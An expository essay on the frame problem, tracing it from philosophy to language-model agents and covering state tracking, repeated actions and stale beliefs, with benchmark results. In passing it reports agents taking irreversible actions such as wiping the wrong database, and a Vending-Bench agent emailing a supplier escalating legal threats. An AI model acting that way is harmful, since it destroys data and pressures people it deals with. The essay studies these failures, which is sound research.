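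What is relevant also depends on the circumstances. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (Gryz, 2013) shows this by varying Dennett's story. If the battery were on the floor, it would not matter that the bomb was on the wagon. If it were −100°C outside, the temperature would matter, because the cold would freeze the bomb and make it safe to pull out the wagon. Hubert Dreyfus argued that trying to write down what is relevant in each context leads to a regress, since the program has to recognize the context from certain features, and which features to look at depends on a wider context. Gryz illustrates this with a drawing in which two dots count as eyes only for somebody who has already recognized a face.

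Dreyfus thought researchers had created the frame problem by modelling intelligence as reasoning over stored facts, whereas people mostly rely on skill, their bodies and familiarity with how things go. He thought the problem would disappear with a better model of intelligence.

Drew McDermott replied that people don't solve the frame problem either. A chess novice overlooks consequences even though every relevant fact is on the board. On this view, a robot may update the locations it cares about, forget the spoon, and still count as intelligent. This is the idea of bounded rationality, which holds that a reasoner with limited time does well if it reaches good enough conclusions with reasonable effort. Fodor objected that such a reasoner must stop its search somewhere, and that pointing out that people make mistakes doesn't settle where.

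McDermott's reply is a good answer to the claim that machines cannot be intelligent, since intelligence does not require a perfect search. It is less reassuring when the reasoner can delete databases. Forgetting the spoon and forgetting that the public site depends on production are the same kind of lapse, and which one happens depends on where the search stops.

Fodor also attacked inertia itself. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes a property of every particle in the universe, so whether most things stay the same depends on which properties one counts. Gryz answers that ordinary properties cause the same problem. The locations of elementary particles change constantly, and we ignore them because they don't matter to what we do, so the problem is again one of relevance. Language models get their vocabulary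 from people, who rarely need concepts like "fridgeon". This solves the problem in practice, but it doesn't provide a principle for choosing the right properties.

### Does the problem return for networks?

Most of these arguments were aimed at programs that store facts as sentences. Haselager and Van Rappard (1998), in *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, argued that the frame problem was "no less serious" for neural networks than for classical programs. Networks looked promising because they spread information over many units instead of keeping one sentence per fact. But Haselager and Van Rappard doubted that such representations could hold and process large amounts of complexly structured information, or that the small demonstrations of the time would scale up. The Stanford Encyclopedia also cites Richard Samuels (2010) for the view that the problem can arise for networks.

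The doubt about scale has not held up well. Language models now handle structured descriptions of dozens of objects and relations, and by 2024 they could predict most effects of actions on them.

A more general argument applies however a system stores its knowledge. No system with limited time can consult everything, so every system needs some way to choose what to consult. This argument is now much weaker for text inside the context window. R1D1 went through consequences one at a time, whereas standard attention compares each token with all the earlier ones in parallel, and engineers can calculate in advance how much computation this takes. The model may still give a fact too little weight, but it doesn't run out of time before reaching it.

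The argument still holds for anything outside the context window. Files, databases, logs and web pages affect the model only if the agent makes a tool call to read them. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody first has to suspect that bananas and mandolins matter. An agent with a search tool likewise has to suspect that something matters before it searches. In the wrong-database example, one command would have shown which database the agent was connected to, but nothing prompted the agent to run it. An agent that rechecked every fact that might have changed would run out of time to act, as R1D1 did. For a language-model agent, Fodor's question becomes what to observe before acting, and when to stop.

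*Machines of Meaning* (2024) describes another limitation, which it calls the "prediction frame problem". It argues that current models work only in well-defined, static environments, because they are confined to their training data and cannot learn incrementally. This claim is too strong for agents, which can read a file written a minute ago and act on it. However, an agent retains what it learns this way only as long as the text is kept.

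### Predicting effects one action at a time

Several benchmarks test whether a model can work out the result of a series of actions. TRAC (He and colleagues, 2023) uses only stacked blocks and at most five actions. ActionReasoningBench (Handa and colleagues, 2025) covers several planning domains, with sequences of up to 19 actions. ACPBench (Kokel and colleagues, 2025) uses true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, while its sequel, ACPBench Hard, requires open-ended answers. Wu and Liu used all of these except ACPBench Hard.

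The study used seven domains and four types of question from ActionReasoningBench. One type asks whether a sequence of actions is possible. The other three, on effects, fluent tracking and state tracking, list statements about the situation after the actions and ask whether all of them are true. A single false statement makes the answer "false", so a model that gets nearly every fact right can still get the question wrong.

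In the simplest condition, the model read the whole problem and answered it. ProRAC used progression, with a language model in place of a logical update rule. The model first extracted the starting state, the actions and the question. Then, in a separate call for each action, it received the current state and the domain description, checked the action's preconditions, and wrote out the new state of every object. A final call compared the question with the last state.

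Averaged over the seven domains, with equal weight for each, the percentages of correct answers without and with these updates were:

| Model | Possible or not | Effects | Fluent tracking | State tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81 → 93 | 78 → 95 | 84 → 95 | 76 → 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86 → 95 | 79 → 97 | 85 → 95 | 75 → 84 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76 → 84 | 71 → 67 | 79 → 79 | 68 → 69 |

The two larger models improved on every type of question. GPT-4o-mini, the smallest, clearly improved only at judging whether the actions were possible. Writing out the steps was not enough by itself. When DeepSeek-V3 worked through the actions in a single answer, after seeing two examples, its state-tracking average fell to 67%. Wu and Liu think separate calls help because each prompt is short. ProRAC's prompts also contain a handwritten description of the domain, which may account for some of the gain.

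The opposite happened in one domain, Visitall, where a robot moves between connected places and the starting description lists every connection. With updates, GPT-4o became much better at judging whether actions were possible (69% to 95%) and somewhat better on effects (86% to 95%), but its state-tracking score dropped from 80% to 53%. Those two state-tracking scores would fit a set of 15 questions. If so, the drop is from 12 correct answers to 8, which is too few to support a strong conclusion. DeepSeek-V3's score fell only from 73% to 69%.

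Wu and Liu blame the long list of connections, which makes it hard for a model to extract the state and update it accurately. The method probably makes this worse, because the model has to rewrite the complete state after every move even though no action changes a connection. Suppose there are 100 connections and 19 moves, and the model copies each connection correctly 99.9% of the time. It makes 1,900 copies, and the chance that all of them are right is about 15%. This is the inferential frame problem, where effort goes into carrying forward facts that no action has changed. Editing only the facts that change would avoid the copying.

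On ACPBench, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 97% without help on true-or-false questions about the results of actions. On a harder task, which asks whether a sequence of actions is valid, can be carried out, or achieves a goal, updates lowered its average from 92% to 77%. Wu and Liu noticed that models sometimes rejected valid sequences, and a method that checks preconditions before every action gives the model more opportunities to do so.

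Wu and Liu traced the wrong answers to frame, ramification and qualification errors, but did not count how many there were of each kind. Some apparent errors turned out to be mistakes in the benchmark. In one problem with 19 actions, the second action has a hoist put down a crate it isn't holding, but the answer key lists the sequence as possible. Wu and Liu corrected the mistakes they found by hand and used the revised questions, though they could not check every question.

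All three models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026. Accumulating errors are a more general problem. ProRAC builds each state on the one before, so an early mistake can make every later state wrong. If a model gets 95% of 19-action problems right and errors keep accumulating at the same rate, it will get about 45% of 300-action problems right. An agent has the advantage that it reads the results of its actions and can correct its predictions. It depends on prediction mainly for effects that the results don't show, such as the outage in the database example.

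### What can a passed prompt show?

Oka (2025) tested the philosophers' version more directly in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*. The prompt casts the model as a city guide and lists ten facts, including a broken-down car, children playing in a square, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, train delays and mimosa in bloom. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model must decide which facts affect the route and which it can ignore. The prompt then adds that a path near the café has closed and that the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum.

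Thirteen models each answered five times, with no examples in the prompt. ChatGPT-4o graded the answers on six criteria, including adaptability and the selection of relevant information, with a maximum score of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, ChatGPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The best of the small open models, Phi-3, averaged 28.0, and several scored 10 or less. Oka concludes that some models may be acquiring the capacities needed to give meaningful and stable answers to such problems.

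The grader was one of the models under test. Oka numbered the answers to hide which model had written them, but the grader could still have favored answers in its own style. A more basic problem is that the prompt contains no map, so no route can be right or wrong, and the grader could judge only whether an answer sounded sensible.

The prompt writer has also done most of the task that defeated Dennett's robots, by reducing a city to ten facts, telling the model that some are irrelevant, and stating what has changed. R2D1 had to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones itself, without a list and with a bomb about to go off. A good answer shows that a model can sort a short list when asked. This is useful to know because a program that reasons by deduction alone would need explicit rules to do the same.

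Dennett's essay provides the basis for a tougher test. He wants a robot that makes midnight snacks to be surprised by a trick plate, mayonnaise as hard as concrete, or a beer glass glued to the shelf. It can be surprised only if it expected something else. A comparable test for an agent would be to plant an unannounced oddity in its environment, such as a production address in the output of a routine command, and record whether the agent changes its plan. This would measure whether relevant information affects what the agent does, instead of whether the model can identify such information when asked.

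### How a network keeps track

Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how a system can be sensitive to what is relevant in a given context. By that definition, a working system does not solve the problem if nobody understands how it works. Dreyfus expected the explanation not to involve internal representations of the world. In *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, Salay considers that conclusion too hasty. Researchers can look inside a language model and find out how it tracks a changing state.

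Some changes are easy to track. In the database example, the model only needs to find the latest `point` action in the agent's own record to determine where the agent last pointed the connection. Attention is well suited to that kind of search. Other changes depend on everything that came before. Suppose five servers have five different roles, one of them production, and an administrator repeatedly swaps the roles of two servers. To work out which server is now production, the model has to combine all the swaps in order, not just find the last one.

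Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that language models trained on this type of problem, which mathematicians call composing permutations, learn one of two methods. In the first, the network combines neighbouring swaps into larger rearrangements, then combines those, and so on. Sixteen swaps become eight rearrangements, then four, two and one, so four rounds are enough. In the second, the network first works out whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements (60 of the 120 for five servers), and then uses the first method to narrow down the rest. Models that learned the first method alone tended to generalize better.

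Neither method updates the state one action at a time, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. The number of sequential operations it can perform to produce a token therefore doesn't grow with the length of the input. Complexity theorists have shown that transformers with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Composing permutations of five objects is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, where circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, as theorists generally assume, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the five-server problem for sequences of every length in a single pass.

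The limit is less severe in practice than it sounds, because large models have dozens of layers and combining swaps in pairs takes nine rounds for 300 swaps and 20 for a million. A network could do this in theory, but training may not produce one that does it reliably.

Writing out intermediate steps removes the obstacle. If the model writes down the full arrangement after each swap, it only has to read that arrangement and apply the next swap, and the number of successive operations grows with the length of the task. ProRAC works this way, and so does a model that reasons in writing before it answers. An agent that moves between tool calls without writing anything down has to reconstruct the state from the transcript each time, within the depth of its network.

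## Why do agents repeat actions they have already taken?

Agents repeat actions for four reasons. They may have lost the record of the action, they may have the record but fail to work out what the action achieved, the action may have failed without their noticing, or they may understand the situation but have no better plan. Only the failure to work out an action's effect belongs to the frame problem. In the most detailed measurements so far, lost records explain about half of the repetition by agents that work from summaries. The other half happens while the record is still in the context window, and much of it seems to come from choosing the next action poorly.

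### Two wipes in a log

Suppose the log of the database task shows that the agent wiped staging twice. As in the earlier example, the agent may have lost its record of the first wipe and the load that followed it during compaction, so it started again.

The agent may also still have both steps in its context window but fail to infer that staging now holds the new data, so it wipes staging again as if the old data were still there. This missed inference counts as a persistence error in the earlier classification of failures.

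The wipe may also never have worked. If the agent's account has no permission to delete data and the tool returns no error, the load stops because staging is not empty, and the agent wipes again with the same result. This unnoticed failure falls under the qualification problem because a precondition was missing.

Finally, the agent may repeat its actions even when it understands the state correctly. The wipe works, but the file with the new data is damaged, so the load stops halfway and reports an error. The agent knows that staging is half full and why, but it wipes and loads again because it has no better plan.

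If the agent wipes a second time because it lost a record or missed an inference, it destroys the new data. In the other two cases, the second wipe only wastes time. The remedies also differ. A better summary would restore a lost record but would not repair a damaged file.

The program around the model can also keep a loop going. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) points out that a loop can run forever without an effective limit on it, such as a maximum number of turns, a timeout or a budget. These limits stop the repetition but don't fix its cause.

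### Telling the agent the state

One way to tell the causes apart is to give the agent the correct state of the world before each step and see whether the repetition stops. In the database case, the harness would insert a line stating that the agent is connected to staging and that staging holds the new data. If the agent still wiped staging, the cause could not be a lack of information.

This test cannot distinguish a lost record from a missed inference, because an agent that is given the state needs neither the record nor the inference. To separate those two, experimenters have to restore the record of past actions without adding any conclusions. If the agent makes proper use of what it is given, the repetition should respond as follows:

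| Cause | Restore the record | Supply the correct state | Supply the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost record | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Missed inference | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| Unnoticed failure | Continues | May stop, since the agent learns that the action had no effect | Stops |
| No better plan | Continues | Continues | Stops |

Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) carried out the most systematic experiment of this kind in *LUMINA*. They call the source of perfect information an oracle. An oracle is very hard to build for real office or coding work, so they used three games in which a program can compute the true state and the best moves at every step.

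- In ListWorld, the agent must cut a list down to a target list, removing elements by position and from left to right. Each removal shifts the later positions. If the agent removes b from [a, b, c, d, e], d moves from position 3 to position 2 (counting from 0). An agent that overlooks the shift will remove e by mistake and cannot put it back.
- In TreeWorld, the agent looks for a node with a given value by asking for the children of one node at a time. It has to remember which nodes it has not yet explored.
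- In GridWorld, the agent crosses a square grid to a goal within a cost budget, and stepping into a hole costs extra.

The state oracle added a short description of the current state, such as the agent's position on the grid. The planning oracle described an optimal move for the next turn as a subtask that required no thinking ahead. A third intervention deleted the history and left the agent with only the state description, so it was always used with the state oracle. That made six combinations, including no help. The main tests used four open Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Gemma 3 and GPT-4o played ListWorld as a check.

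Most of the interventions raised the success rate, but how much they helped depended on the game. Perfect state tracking gave the largest gain in TreeWorld, probably because the search involves a lot of backtracking. It made little difference in GridWorld, where planning helped and deleting the history hurt performance. In ListWorld, deleting the history helped most and planning hints helped little. Even with a hint about which element to remove next, the agent may have to work out that element's current position.

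Rakhsha and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. Because larger models do better without help and have less to gain, the researchers gave them harder tasks, so that all sizes succeeded about equally often. On these tasks, planning helped every size by a similar amount, but state tracking helped the larger models more. Deleting the history helped the 4B and 8B models but hurt the 14B and 32B models, and GPT-4o showed signs of the same harm. The larger models' greater gain from state tracking may partly be due to task length, since harder tasks are also longer and leave more to keep track of.

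Deleting the history was harmful even though the state description contained everything an agent needed to choose the best move. An agent that does not always choose the best move can use its history to notice that it is going in circles. If it sees only its current square on the grid, it cannot know that it has been there before.

The study measured success but did not count repeated actions. In ListWorld, repeating a call is often correct, because removing position 1 twice removes two different elements. TreeWorld matches the problem of repetition most closely, because asking for the same node's children a second time reveals nothing new. State tracking helped a lot there, which suggests that lost records and missed inferences matter when an agent has to search. The GridWorld results suggest that, in other tasks, an agent can know exactly where it is and still go the wrong way.

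### Losing the record

Earlier studies of transcripts already gave some reason to doubt that agents repeat actions only because they forget them. Cemri and Pan (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified failures in 1,642 transcripts from multi-agent systems. Step repetition accounted for 15.7% of the failures, not recognizing when to stop for 12.4%, and loss of conversation history for 2.8%. The gap between repetition and lost history is only suggestive, because the categories describe what was visible in the transcript, and lost records may have caused some of the repetition.

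*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents break down when their context window fills up. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine business for up to 2,000 messages, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a daily fee of $2. It saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could also save notes. Every model had runs that went off course, and some agents got stuck in loops and rarely recovered.

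Across nine models, the correlation between the day the context window filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input length cannot be the only explanation for the breakdowns. The correlation is weak support for this because it depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25, on average, but did not fill its window until day 111. For the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Even that would not prove that full windows cause breakdowns, since an agent that sends fewer messages per day will both fill its window later and run the business for more days.

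The individual timings are better evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context window filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its window filled. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with access to more of their history did worse than those with less.

These models are old, and the 2026 study by Chen and colleagues provides much clearer evidence. They took 300 points from runs of Qwen3-8B, all after the harness had summarized part of the history, and prepared two versions of each, one with the most recent tool call and its result and one without. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with this record and 48.8% without it. In a related test, the wording of the record hardly mattered, and one line stating the action and its result worked almost as well as the original text.

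A missing record therefore causes repetition, but keeping a list of past actions did not eliminate it. Agents repeated actions in 62.7% of tasks when their summaries included a list of the actions they had tried, and in 57.3% with ordinary summaries. A trace of every executed call reduced the figure only to 52.0%.

Agents may repeat actions partly because a small chance of repetition at each step adds up over a run. If an agent has a 3.3% chance of repeating itself at each of 12 steps, it will do so at least once in about a third of its runs. Chen and colleagues observed a similar rate, 29.0%, when the agent had its full history and runs averaged 12 steps.

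The pattern also holds for stronger models. On tasks long enough to trigger summarizing, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated a call in 33.1% of runs with the full history and in 61.9% with summaries. The harness summarized Gemini's history when it reached 1,400 tokens and Qwen's when it reached 4,096. Agents in real use can usually keep far more history, so these experiments are better evidence of what happens when an agent loses its record than of how often that happens.

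### Having the record and missing the inference

Chen and colleagues also studied 150 points where the agent had repeated an action, and varied what the context contained about that action. The agent chose the action in 74% of samples when it had never run it, and equally often when the context described the action as proposed but not run. Immediately after running the action, the agent chose it again in only 4.9% of samples. It chose it in 16.5% with the full history up to the original mistake, and in 53.3% with the record of the action deleted.

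The agent usually infers that it doesn't need to repeat a completed action, but it does so less reliably as more text accumulates after the record of that action. This is the best evidence for missed inference as a separate cause of repeated actions, because the agent has the facts it needs and still fails to draw the conclusion.

The agent also repeated calls when it had reason to, even with the record in view. At 80 other points, an earlier call to the same tool had returned a different result, so trying again was reasonable, and the agent did so in 51.7% of samples. It had some sense of which results were settled and which might have changed, and a rule against all repetition would keep it from acting on that.

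*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes more of the problem to missed inference. It describes two common failures, taking actions whose preconditions do not hold and getting stuck in loops of unproductive actions, and states that both often reflect an imperfect internal model of how the environment works. This explanation is plausible, but the paper includes it in describing the problem and does not present it as a measured result.

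### Failing without noticing

The clearest case of an unnoticed failure is the worst run of OpenAI's o3-mini in *Vending-Bench*. The model stopped using the required format for tool calls and began writing its intentions as ordinary text. It repeatedly wrote that it was advancing the simulation to the next day, but no tool ran, so the day never changed. The harness replied each time with an instruction to continue by using its tools, which did not indicate that the calls were failing. This went on for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended.

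More often, the agents misread the state of an order. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent assumed the goods had arrived by that morning. When it tried to stock the machine, it got an error because the delivery was due later that day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents tended to look for other explanations. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before a delivery arrived, and then emailed the supplier every day with increasingly extreme legal threats about goods that were already in storage. An accurate inventory record would have removed the reason for those emails.

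### Knowing the state and having no better plan

Lost information does not seem to be the main cause of repetition, since reminding an agent of earlier results did not reduce it in one test. Chen and colleagues used a blocker that refused to run any repeated call and returned the earlier result with a warning. Qwen3-8B proposed a call it had already run in 71.3% of tasks with the blocker and 69.8% without it, and its success rate barely changed. In the tasks with repeated proposals under the blocker, it made nearly seven on average, so it often tried again after the harness had just shown it the earlier result.

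Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, found something similar with Jev, a fast decision model that picks from a list of possible actions without writing out any reasoning. Before each choice, Jev received the goal, the latest observation, the full history and a table of confirmed facts, such as the locations of objects. It still went round in circles. In MapReader, a game about finding and fetching things, it solved all 36 tasks in which it did not repeat itself and only 3 of the 64 in which it did. (A repetition here means taking the same action at least a third time in the same observed state.)

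They then compared two remedies. The first blocked repeated actions and made Jev choose something else, which reduced excess repetitions from 5,462 to about 40 and raised success from 39% to 62%. The second let a language model take over for up to two actions whenever Jev was about to repeat itself. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in this role, success rose to 97% even though 282 excess repetitions remained, so giving Jev a useful alternative helped more than blocking its repetitions.

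Planning may not have been the only thing missing, because a language model may also be better than Jev at drawing conclusions from the table of facts. Timing also mattered. When a different model, GLM-5.3, stepped in at loops, success in MapReader was 99%, compared with 74% when it stepped in at random moments for about the same number of actions.

Repetition is less useful as a warning sign when a single mistake can do permanent damage, such as wiping the wrong database, because the damage can happen before the agent repeats anything. In a cooking game, GPT-6-Astra solved all 100 tasks when it chose every action, but only 83 when it stepped in after Jev began to loop. All 17 failures followed an irreversible action by Jev.

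More accurate observations do not always reduce repetition. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), trials with more action loops had fewer successes (a correlation of −0.69), and moderate noise in the agent's observations was associated with fewer loops and more successes. If most loops came from mistaken beliefs about the world, noise should have made them more common. The noise may have helped by interrupting repeated patterns of action, though the evidence is only a correlation.

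Training can also reduce repetition without giving the agent more information. Chen and colleagues took repeated actions from an agent's own runs, paired each with the first later action that broke the loop, and trained the model to prefer the action that broke the loop. With the same kind of summaries, Qwen3-8B went from repeating actions in 57.3% of tasks to 6.1%. Its success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%, and its runs became about a third as long.

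When tested at points where the original had looped, the trained small model was no more likely to choose the recorded way out. Instead, it declared the task finished in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%, so it had partly switched from repeating actions to giving up. The 14B and 32B versions gained about seven percentage points in success, which suggests that they had better actions to take once they stopped repeating earlier ones.

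### How much does each cause explain?

With summaries, 57.3% of Qwen3-8B's runs contained a repeated call. In 32.1% of runs, the harness had already summarized every call that the agent repeated. In the other 25.2%, the agent repeated at least one call whose full text was still in its context window. By this rough measure, lost records explain up to 56% of the runs with repetition. A comparison with full-history runs gives a similar estimate of 49%, since the share of runs with repetition was 28.3 percentage points lower without summaries.

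The frame problem can explain at most the remaining 44% or so, provided that the summaries really did lose the calls they replaced. Missed inferences cause some of these repeats and the lack of a better plan causes others, but no study has cleanly separated the two. The lack of a plan probably causes more of them, because Qwen3-8B kept proposing calls whose results the harness had just repeated to it, and Jev looped even when it had the relevant facts available.

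Nobody has measured what share of loops come from unnoticed failures. A detector that looks for identical calls with identical results cannot distinguish these loops from others, and it would have missed o3-mini's 1,300 messages because no tool ran. To separate loops caused by missed inferences from those caused by the lack of a plan, researchers would have to give agents the correct state during ordinary tool-using tasks, as Rakhsha and colleagues did in their games, and count repeated calls as well as successes.

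## Why do agents act on facts that are no longer true?

Sometimes an agent acts on an outdated fact because it never learned of the change. Other times the agent has the new information in its memory or context window but acts on the old fact anyway. Most experiments so far have tested this second case. The best models tested usually recognize an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but they often go along with a request that assumes the old fact is still true. They also do worse when they have to infer the change from what they have read.

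### Wrong all along, or out of date?

A belief may be false because it was always wrong, or because the world has changed since the agent formed it. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) that the two cases need different rules. They used "revision" for taking in new information about a world that has stayed the same, and "update" for changing a description to match a world that has changed.

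*A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno, 2024) gives an example where the difference matters. Rooms A and B each have a light that comes on when something moves in the room and stays on until somebody switches it off by hand. An agent outside believes that the lights are either both on or both off. If a camera then shows that the light in B is on, and the agent is certain that nobody has entered either room, it should conclude that the light in A is on too. Suppose the agent instead sees a robot go into B. It again learns that the light in B is on, but the robot may have just triggered it, so the light in A could be on or off.

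Revision removes the possibilities that the news rules out. The agent began with two, "both on" and "both off", and only "both on" remains. Update instead works out what each possibility would have become. "Both on" stays the same and "both off" becomes "only B on", so the agent still has two possibilities.

The agent in the wrong-database case faces the same choice if it discovers that its connection leads to production. If a configuration file was wrong from the start, every command the agent has run went to production. If a deployment moved the connection an hour ago, only the commands from the last hour did.

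Many situations call for both. Boutilier (1995), in *Generalized Update*, describes a warehouse agent that has heard a forecast of snow on a road and expects its trucks to be late. One of them arrives on time. The truck's location has changed, which calls for an update, but the arrival also suggests that it never snowed. The agent should therefore revise that belief and expect the other trucks on time as well. Boutilier's agent looks for the least surprising explanation of what it observes, by adding three scores:

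$$\kappa(w \xrightarrow{e} v) = \kappa(w) + \mu_w(e) + \kappa_{w,e}(v)$$

Here $\kappa(w)$ is how surprising it would be if the world had been in state $w$, $\mu_w(e)$ is how surprising event $e$ would be in that state, and $\kappa_{w,e}(v)$ is how surprising it would be for $e$ to lead to state $v$. A score of 0 means not surprising at all. Suppose a wrong configuration file scores 3, a deployment that moves the connection scores 1, and everything else scores 0. The agent should conclude that a deployment moved the connection. If it then learns that nobody has deployed anything this week, a wrong configuration file becomes the better explanation.

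### Changes that nobody states

The earlier examples of the move to Portland and the broken leg come from STALE, a benchmark that Chao and colleagues published in May 2026. It tests whether a system notices, without being told, that a later message has made an earlier one out of date. Each of its 400 scenarios pairs a message with a later one that conflicts with it. A language model wrote the pairs, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The researchers then placed each pair among conversations on other subjects, up to 150,000 tokens in all. Each scenario has three questions, for a total of 1,200.

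Conflicts between explicit statements are much easier to handle. The benchmark MemoryAgentBench includes lists of facts in which later statements replace earlier ones. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, wrote a simple program that always takes the newest statement about a fact, and it answered 80.25% of the questions correctly. For 67 of the questions it missed, the official answer depends on statements that later ones in the list had replaced. Such a program would not help with the move to Portland, because no later message mentions Seattle.

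STALE has two types of conflict. In type I, both messages are about the same fact, such as where the user lives. The system has to infer that a user with a new home in Portland normally no longer lives in Seattle, much as connecting to one database ends the connection to another under the effect rule for `point`.

In type II, a change in one fact makes another false. When the user reports a broken leg, the system has to infer that the daily bike rides have stopped. This is the ramification problem in ordinary language, because the user reports only the direct change, just as the wipe tool reports only an empty database. A language model doesn't need a state constraint linking legs to cycling, but it has to make the connection at the right moment.

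Some type II conflicts require diagnosis, which is reasoning from an effect back to its cause, rather than ramification. In one, a user who had got used to life in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The scorpion is good evidence that the user has moved away from Portland, but it didn't cause the move. The type II scores therefore probably measure a mixture of diagnosis and ramification.

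Following the links between facts is mechanical once somebody has supplied them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, store an agent's memories in a graph that records which ones depend on which. When a hotel turns out to be sold out, the system marks the old memory as superseded and flags the claims and decisions that rest on it. The idea goes back to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, which recorded the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew it when a reason failed. But the test supplied the links ready-made, so it didn't cover the hard part of a type II conflict, which is realizing that two facts are connected, such as those about a leg and a commute.

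### Three ways of asking

STALE asks about each outdated fact in three ways. For the cyclist, they are:

- **Direct question:** does the user still commute by bike?
- **False premise:** since the user rides a bike every day, can the assistant write a maintenance plan?
- **Open request:** can the assistant suggest a commute plan for this week? The request mentions neither the bike nor the injury.

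A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time. The table gives the percentage of good answers for three models that read the whole conversation and for CUPMem, a memory system that Chao and colleagues built. The last two rows come from *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, in which Sun and He (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 with and without StateAuditor, a program that checks and repairs the model's answers.

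| System | Type I: direct | Type I: premise | Type I: open | Type II: direct | Type II: premise | Type II: open | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 2 | 29 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 | 4 | 39 | 42 | 3.5 | 23 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 30 | 71 | 69 | 14 | 55 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91 | 78 | 32 | 89 | 75 | 43 | 68.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, retrieved excerpts | 61.5 | 21.5 | 63.5 | 29 | 12.5 | 49 | 39.5 |
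| Claude Sonnet 5 with StateAuditor | 80 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 63 | 62 | 75.5 | 73.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2%, the best result for a model without extra machinery. It recognized 92% of type I changes when asked directly, but rejected the false premise only 30% of the time. When asked for the maintenance plan, a careful assistant would mention the user's leg injury. Accepting the premise can still be reasonable, because the request is the newest message and the user's claim to ride every day could mean that the leg has healed.

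Claude Sonnet 5's 39.5% is not comparable with Gemini's score because Claude saw only a few thousand tokens of excerpts and a different model graded its answers. The excerpts contained both the old and the new evidence in about 58% of cases. Stronger models have come out since both studies, so the scores are a better guide to which questions are hard than to how often the best current models fail.

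### Having the news and not using it

A memory system can retrieve new evidence and still not use it. In the STALE study, this happened often with LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model. For open requests, LightMem's search returned the new evidence 67.8% of the time, but 78.6% of the answers given with that evidence were still wrong. For requests with a false premise, the search returned the evidence 77.5% of the time, and 99.0% of the answers given with it were wrong.

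Many of LightMem's errors began when it stored the new message. It looked up the three most similar memories, which included the old evidence in 60.5% of cases. But it changed only 3.3% of those old memories, so outdated facts were still in memory alongside the new ones when a question came up.

Models that read the whole conversation may also leave the conflict between an old message and a new one unresolved until they read the question. Chao and colleagues measured attention in two Qwen3.5 models and found little from the new message to the old one. Attention from the question to each message was much stronger, and when the models answered correctly, relatively more of it tended to go to the new message. If a model chooses between the messages only when it reads the question, a question that mentions daily cycling could easily lead it to choose the old message. This evidence is correlational,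 so it doesn't prove that this is what causes the errors.

CUPMem resolves the conflict as soon as the new message arrives. It checks the stored facts that the message might affect, directly or indirectly, and marks each as current, outdated or unresolved. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The system answered about 90% of direct questions correctly, but still scored only 32% on type I open requests and 43% on type II.

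According to Sun and He, an ordinary checker can miss an outdated assumption because it compares only the claims stated in a draft answer with memory. A list of weekend outings around Seattle, for example, assumes that the user lives there but never says so. When GPT-5.5 checked answers this way, it found the outdated assumption in 88% of cases for direct questions and 100% for false premises, but only 38% for open requests.

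They define an answer as dependent on a fact if changing the fact would change the substance of the answer, even if the answer doesn't mention it. StateAuditor therefore starts from the facts that have changed and checks the draft answer against each one. However, many of its corrections are unnecessary. In conversations without any conflict, the full version rewrote 80% of answers, mostly to add a question for the user. A version limited to repairing errors rewrote 3% and scored 72.3% on STALE, almost as much as the full version.

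Dates can also mislead a model. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Qwen3-8B never followed a plain outdated note when the prompt also contained the correct current value. When the experimenters made the note look newer and more plausible, the model always followed it. Dating an unlabelled note just one day later than the current value sharply increased errors, and a longer gap added few more. A note's date shows when somebody wrote it, which may be long after its content stopped being true. Working out the current value before prompting the model brought accuracy close to 100% for all four model sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

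### Overlooking the result of an action

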